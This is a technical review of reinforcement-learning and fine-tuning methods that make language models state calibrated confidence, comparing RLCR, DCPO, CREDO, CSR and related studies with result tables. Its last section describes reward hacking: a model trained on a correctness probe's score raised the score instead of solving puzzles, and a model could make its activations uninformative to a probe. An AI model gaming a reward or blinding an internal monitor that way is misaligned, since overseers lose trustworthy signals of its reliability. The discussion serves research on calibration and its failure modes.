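The penalty $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If $p = 0.6$, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% gives 0.24. The remaining term, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the correctness score and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest 60% answer would average −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Adding the correctness score raises the honest answer's average to 0.36 and leaves the deliberately wrong answer at 0. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, can't replace the Brier penalty because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest 50% answer would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19,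 still below the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

The reward also favours good ranking. Its average over many answers is accuracy minus the Brier score. In the first section's example, where 60 of 100 answers are correct, stating 60% every time gives an average reward of 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, while stating the probe's figures gives 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. A model with the probe's information in its activations would get a higher reward by using it, so training on this reward could in principle close the ranking gap as well as the level gap. The forecasting prompt that Sarfati and colleagues used describes the same reward minus 1, which may help explain why their forecaster had no ranking gap.

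### Results with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues started from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, so their comparison shows the effect of a model's first round of reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table also gives averages over six datasets not used in training.

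| Model and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
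| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's ECE, Brier score and error rate were all 0.37 on HotpotQA and all 0.46 on the other datasets. A model with these error rates would get exactly these scores if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. The model didn't have to state its confidence during this training, so the collapse towards 100% was a side effect.

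RLCR made the stated confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy. The written analysis explains only a small part of the gain. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The improvement was less complete on unfamiliar questions, where ECE was still 0.21. In another test, the researchers sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on other datasets.

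On HotpotQA, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better than the probe did, but the probe was weak because it was linear and used only the final layer, which is often not the best one. The correctness-trained model's token probabilities had the highest AUROC in the table, and rescaling them on labelled answers would probably have removed much of their calibration error.

The ranking gap after outcome-reward training is clearer in the mathematics experiment, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.65 and stated confidence had 0.47. The study didn't probe the base model, so we can't tell whether the correctness reward had widened the gap. RLCR raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.67. Adding a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR raised it to 0.78, as high as that of a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that read the problem and the solution. However, the added stage also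 reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the correctness-trained model.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

When a single reward covers both the answer and the stated confidence, a bad confidence rating can lead training to discourage good reasoning. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, six are correct with 90% confidence, one is correct with 20%, and one is wrong with 90%. Under RLCR, the rewards are 0.99, 0.36 and −0.81 respectively, and the group average is 0.69. The correct attempt with 20% confidence falls below this average, so GRPO makes its reasoning less likely along with its confidence rating.

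DCPO, the method from Ma and colleagues, avoids this by dividing each response at a marker.

1. The tokens before the marker contain the reasoning and the answer. Their reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
2. The tokens after the marker contain the confidence. Their reward is $-|q - t|$, where the target $t$ is a weighted average of the group's accuracy and the attempt's own correctness.
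3. GRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward and applies it only to the corresponding tokens.

The group's accuracy is a steadier target for confidence than the result of a single attempt. If six of eight attempts are correct, and the group's accuracy and the attempt's own result have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a correct attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy teaches the model to recognise hard questions, and the individual result teaches it to recognise bad attempts.

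DCPO lowered Qwen3-8B's average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128. RLCR lowered it to 0.139, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was accuracy, at 60.8% compared with 56.5%. GRPO scored 60.4%, or 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence rating. DCPO therefore kept the accuracy gain from ordinary training, while RLCR was about 1 or 4 points less accurate than GRPO, depending on the prompt. Giving all tokens the same combined reward lowered DCPO's accuracy to 57.3% and raised its ECE to 0.258, which the researchers attribute to the gradient conflict discussed earlier.

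The theory behind DCPO doesn't quite fit its reward. The proof that the best stated confidence equals accuracy assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that only the true probability optimises. The absolute difference $|q - t|$ is not such a rule. In the example, a model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones should state 75%, but that would give an average error of 0.19, while stating 87.5% would give 0.125, so the reward favours overconfidence. A squared difference would favour 75%.

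### Stated numbers still bunch together

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with RLCR or DCPO still use only a few confidence figures. It measures this with the effective number of values, $1/\sum_v f_v^2$, where $f_v$ is the share of answers given confidence $v$. If a model states 95% for half its answers, 90% for 30% and 85% for 20%, the effective number is 2.6. It was below ten for every tested method that states a number. On programming tasks, DCPO gave its highest figure to half of all answers, so a user could not have used stated confidence to pick out the best answers within that half.

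Their alternative, CREDO, adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model reaches a confidence slot after its answer and analysis, and software reads the relative probability of the two tokens there:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, then $c$ is 0.75. Because $c$ is a smooth function of the network's weights, training can directly reduce the squared difference between $c$ and its target. RLCR and DCPO must instead sample a number, score it, and make it more or less likely depending on the score. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome was far from the predicted confidence, such as confident mistakes.

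Fan and colleagues repeated the earlier methods on Qwen3-8B and got different results from Ma and colleagues. The table shows averages for mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | ECE, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, Fan and colleagues | ECE, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 43.9% | 0.472 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 70.6% | 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 68.2% | 0.159 |
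| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 72.2% | 0.217 |
| CREDO | – | – | 75.2% | 0.103 |

In the second study, DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR, but it was worse calibrated than plain GRPO. The two studies used different prompts, training settings and partly different tests, so DCPO's low ECE seems to depend on such details. GRPO lowered ECE in the second study almost entirely by raising accuracy. Average stated confidence, again estimated by adding accuracy and ECE, was about 0.91 both before and after training.

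GRPO also raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.644 to an average of 0.775, whereas the AUROC fell in Ma and colleagues' run. The standard deviation across three GRPO runs was 0.062, compared with about 0.01 for RLCR and DCPO. This larger variation would be expected if a correctness reward leaves the ranking of stated confidence partly to chance. It also makes a single GRPO run weak evidence of whether GRPO raises or lowers AUROC.

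On mathematics, CREDO had the best accuracy, ECE and AUROC (0.933). On programming, its ECE of 0.064 was only slightly better than RLCR's 0.075. Both the reserved tokens and the direct training contribute to these results. In single runs on mathematics, ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.262 when the researchers trained the two-token readout only through rewards, and to 0.251 when they kept the direct training but computed confidence from the probabilities of ordinary digits.

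However, CREDO improves output-distribution confidence, not stated confidence. The model writes only one of the two reserved tokens, so a user sees the probability only if software displays it. CREDO therefore works well for a system that decides which answers to check, but it partly avoids the problem of making a model's own statements informative.

### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent, such as a model shopping on a website, takes many steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state at each step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward compares each stated confidence with the attempt's final outcome.

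In the first experiment, the model learned from recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop. With the task reward alone, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.559, close to the untrained model's 0.502. Adding any of six calibration rewards raised it to between 0.820 and 0.882.

Several limitations weaken this contrast. The task reward was for repeating the recorded action, not for succeeding. Only 56% of the outputs from that version had a readable confidence figure, and Hathidara counted the rest as 50%, which creates ties and pulls AUROC towards chance. The test recordings also contained few successes, about 20 steps in all. In a related run on the same task, a formula using only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.850 for the trained confidence. The formula beat the trained confidence in the two text games that Hathidara also tested.

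The second experiment is more informative because the agent learned from its own attempts at ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and the control did receive a reward for success. Over the first three steps, AUROC was 0.689 before training, 0.708 in the control (rewarded for success and readable formatting), and 0.737 to 0.790 with calibration rewards. Over all steps, ECE was 0.419 before training, 0.429 in the control, and 0.053 to 0.115 with calibration rewards. Much of the drop in ECE came from learning that success is rare. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

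Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which controls for difficulty. Early-step AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, and none of the calibration rewards gave a reliable improvement. Training had improved the agent's ability to predict which tasks it would probably fail, but not which attempts at a given task were going wrong. Correctness probes often have the same limitation.

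### Distilling repeated samples into one statement

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* uses supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often its sampled answers are correct. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers set the confidence in the training example, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the title, this target measures accuracy against a reference answer rather than agreement among the samples, so ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5%.

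The planned experiment failed. It used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Nearly all of these questions had high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

A second attempt, outside the registered plan, used all 2,000 questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774. A control that shuffled the same targets among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the gain depended on pairing each question with its own target. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%. It fell by about as much in both attempts, so the wrong answers in the second training set are probably not the main cause.

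The fine-tuned model also used almost only two confidence levels, stating 5% for 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% for 498. Its "5%" answers were right 22.3% of the time and its "95%" answers 77.1% of the time, an average error of nearly 18 percentage points. Rescaling the two levels to 22% and 77% would remove most of that error. Fine-tuning had therefore largely solved the ranking problem, but the stated percentages were still too extreme.

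The ranking improvement carried over only partly to the multiple-choice test MMLU, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. MMLU accuracy rose by 23 points, which is hard to attribute to training on trivia. The study had to use different programs to extract answers before and after training, so this gain needs replication.

### Rewarding agreement among correct answers

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) change the sampled answers instead of the confidence statement. They found that after RLCR training, a Llama model could state different confidence levels for answers with the same meaning. Those answers are either all right or all wrong, so the variation can't reflect correctness.

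CSR adds a second reward to the correctness score. Let $a$ be the share of the other attempts in the group that agree with an answer. A correct answer earns an extra $\lambda a$, and a wrong one earns $\lambda(1-a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight. Training therefore makes correct answers more alike and wrong ones more varied. This targets the repeated wrong answers that semantic entropy can't detect.

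The weight $\lambda$ grows during training and ends above 1, which could cause a problem on hard questions. If one of eight attempts is correct and the other seven all give different wrong answers, the correct attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns $\lambda$, so GRPO would make the only correct answer less likely once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

The researchers trained on HotpotQA and converted semantic entropy $H$ into a confidence of $e^{-H}$. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and three other question-answering datasets.

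| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after correctness reward | AUROC after CSR | ECE before | ECE after correctness reward | ECE after CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

CSR improved both measures for all three models. Compared with the correctness reward, it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 4 points for Llama and by about 1 point for the other two.

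The middle columns also show that training on correctness alone changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by at most 0.02, a measurement missing from the earlier discussion of sharper answers. The loss of useful disagreement therefore did not occur here, but the training may have been too light to cause it, since accuracy on HotpotQA rose by only 2 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

CSR doesn't train a model to state its confidence, and using its signal still requires sampling several answers to every question. It improves output-distribution confidence without changing how the model produces stated confidence, so it could widen the gap between them.

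### Does training reveal a signal or create one?

If a model's activations already contain information about whether its answer is likely to be correct, calibration training may only need to connect that information to the stated confidence; otherwise, it must teach the model something new about its own errors. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that the information is already there and training connects it to the stated confidence. Their reward is equivalent to the RLCR reward, giving $2q - q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

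The researchers used a logit lens to examine how training changed the model's stated confidence. A logit lens applies the network's final token-scoring step to hidden states from earlier layers, showing which token each layer would favour if the computation stopped there. The researchers applied it at the position where the model writes its confidence digit, and grouped the digits into low, middle and high. Before training, the last layers favoured high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted many wrong answers towards low digits and made the ratings of correct answers less extreme.

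The researchers also compared the model's hidden states before and after training using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when their geometry is identical. The score stayed close to 1 in every layer. When they instead trained the model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning, the late layers changed much more. They conclude that training for stated confidence sharpened an existing structure.

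This is plausible, but neither the logit lens nor CKA establishes it. The logit lens shows only information that already favours particular digits, and in the untrained model it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. CKA mostly reflects the directions in which hidden states vary most, so it could stay near 1 even if training added a small new signal. Fitting a probe for correctness at the same position before and after training would test the claim more directly.

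Other studies offer better evidence that a useful internal signal existed before training. In the Gemma distillation study, probes on the model before fine-tuning had AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on layer and token. At the position chosen in advance for the main comparison, the AUROC was 0.805. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774. If the probe's AUROC stayed the same, the gap between the two would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.03. This comparison is approximate because fine-tuning also changed the model's answers.

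Fan and colleagues found that a model loses some information when it states its confidence as a single number. They averaged the possible figures, weighted by the model's probabilities for each digit, instead of using the sampled figure. For a model that would write "0.9" with probability 0.7 and "0.6" with probability 0.3, the average is 0.81. Without further training, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.644 to 0.765 for the untrained model and from 0.775 to 0.864 after GRPO. The gains were only about 0.02 after RLCR and 0.01 after DCPO, which suggests that calibration training had already put most of this information into the written figure.

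They also trained an additional output to predict correctness alongside ordinary GRPO. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.902, compared with 0.820 for the stated confidence of a GRPO model from the same random seed. Training with a correctness reward therefore left a strong signal available, though CREDO's AUROC was higher, at 0.933.

Calibration training probably also improves the model's ability to judge its answers. Graded attempts can teach a model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, just as they teach a probe. A written analysis gives the model more text to base its rating on. Sarfati and colleagues also measured a slight rise in probe AUROC after DCPO. Results on other datasets help separate these explanations, since a rule about HotpotQA questions should be of little use elsewhere. RLCR's AUROC was almost as high on other datasets as on HotpotQA, so it seems to have taught the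 model a fairly general way to rate its answers.

### Rewarding the probe itself

Using a probe's score as the reward can make a model less accurate, even though probes often predict correctness well. Yeung and Ramaswamy used this reward in their Countdown study, which avoids the need to check each answer. Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points as the model learned to raise the probe's score instead of solving the puzzles.

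A high AUROC offers little protection against this, because it is measured on the attempts a model normally produces. If the probe gives a high score to 1 in 100 wrong attempts, its AUROC barely drops. But reinforcement learning makes those attempts more likely, and after enough updates they may be common.

Rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches a probe would be risky, because the model could earn the reward by making the probe's score as uninformative as its own statements. The ranking gap would then close without giving users better information. RLCR, DCPO and CREDO avoid this problem because they compare confidence with checked answers, which the model can't change by altering its activations.
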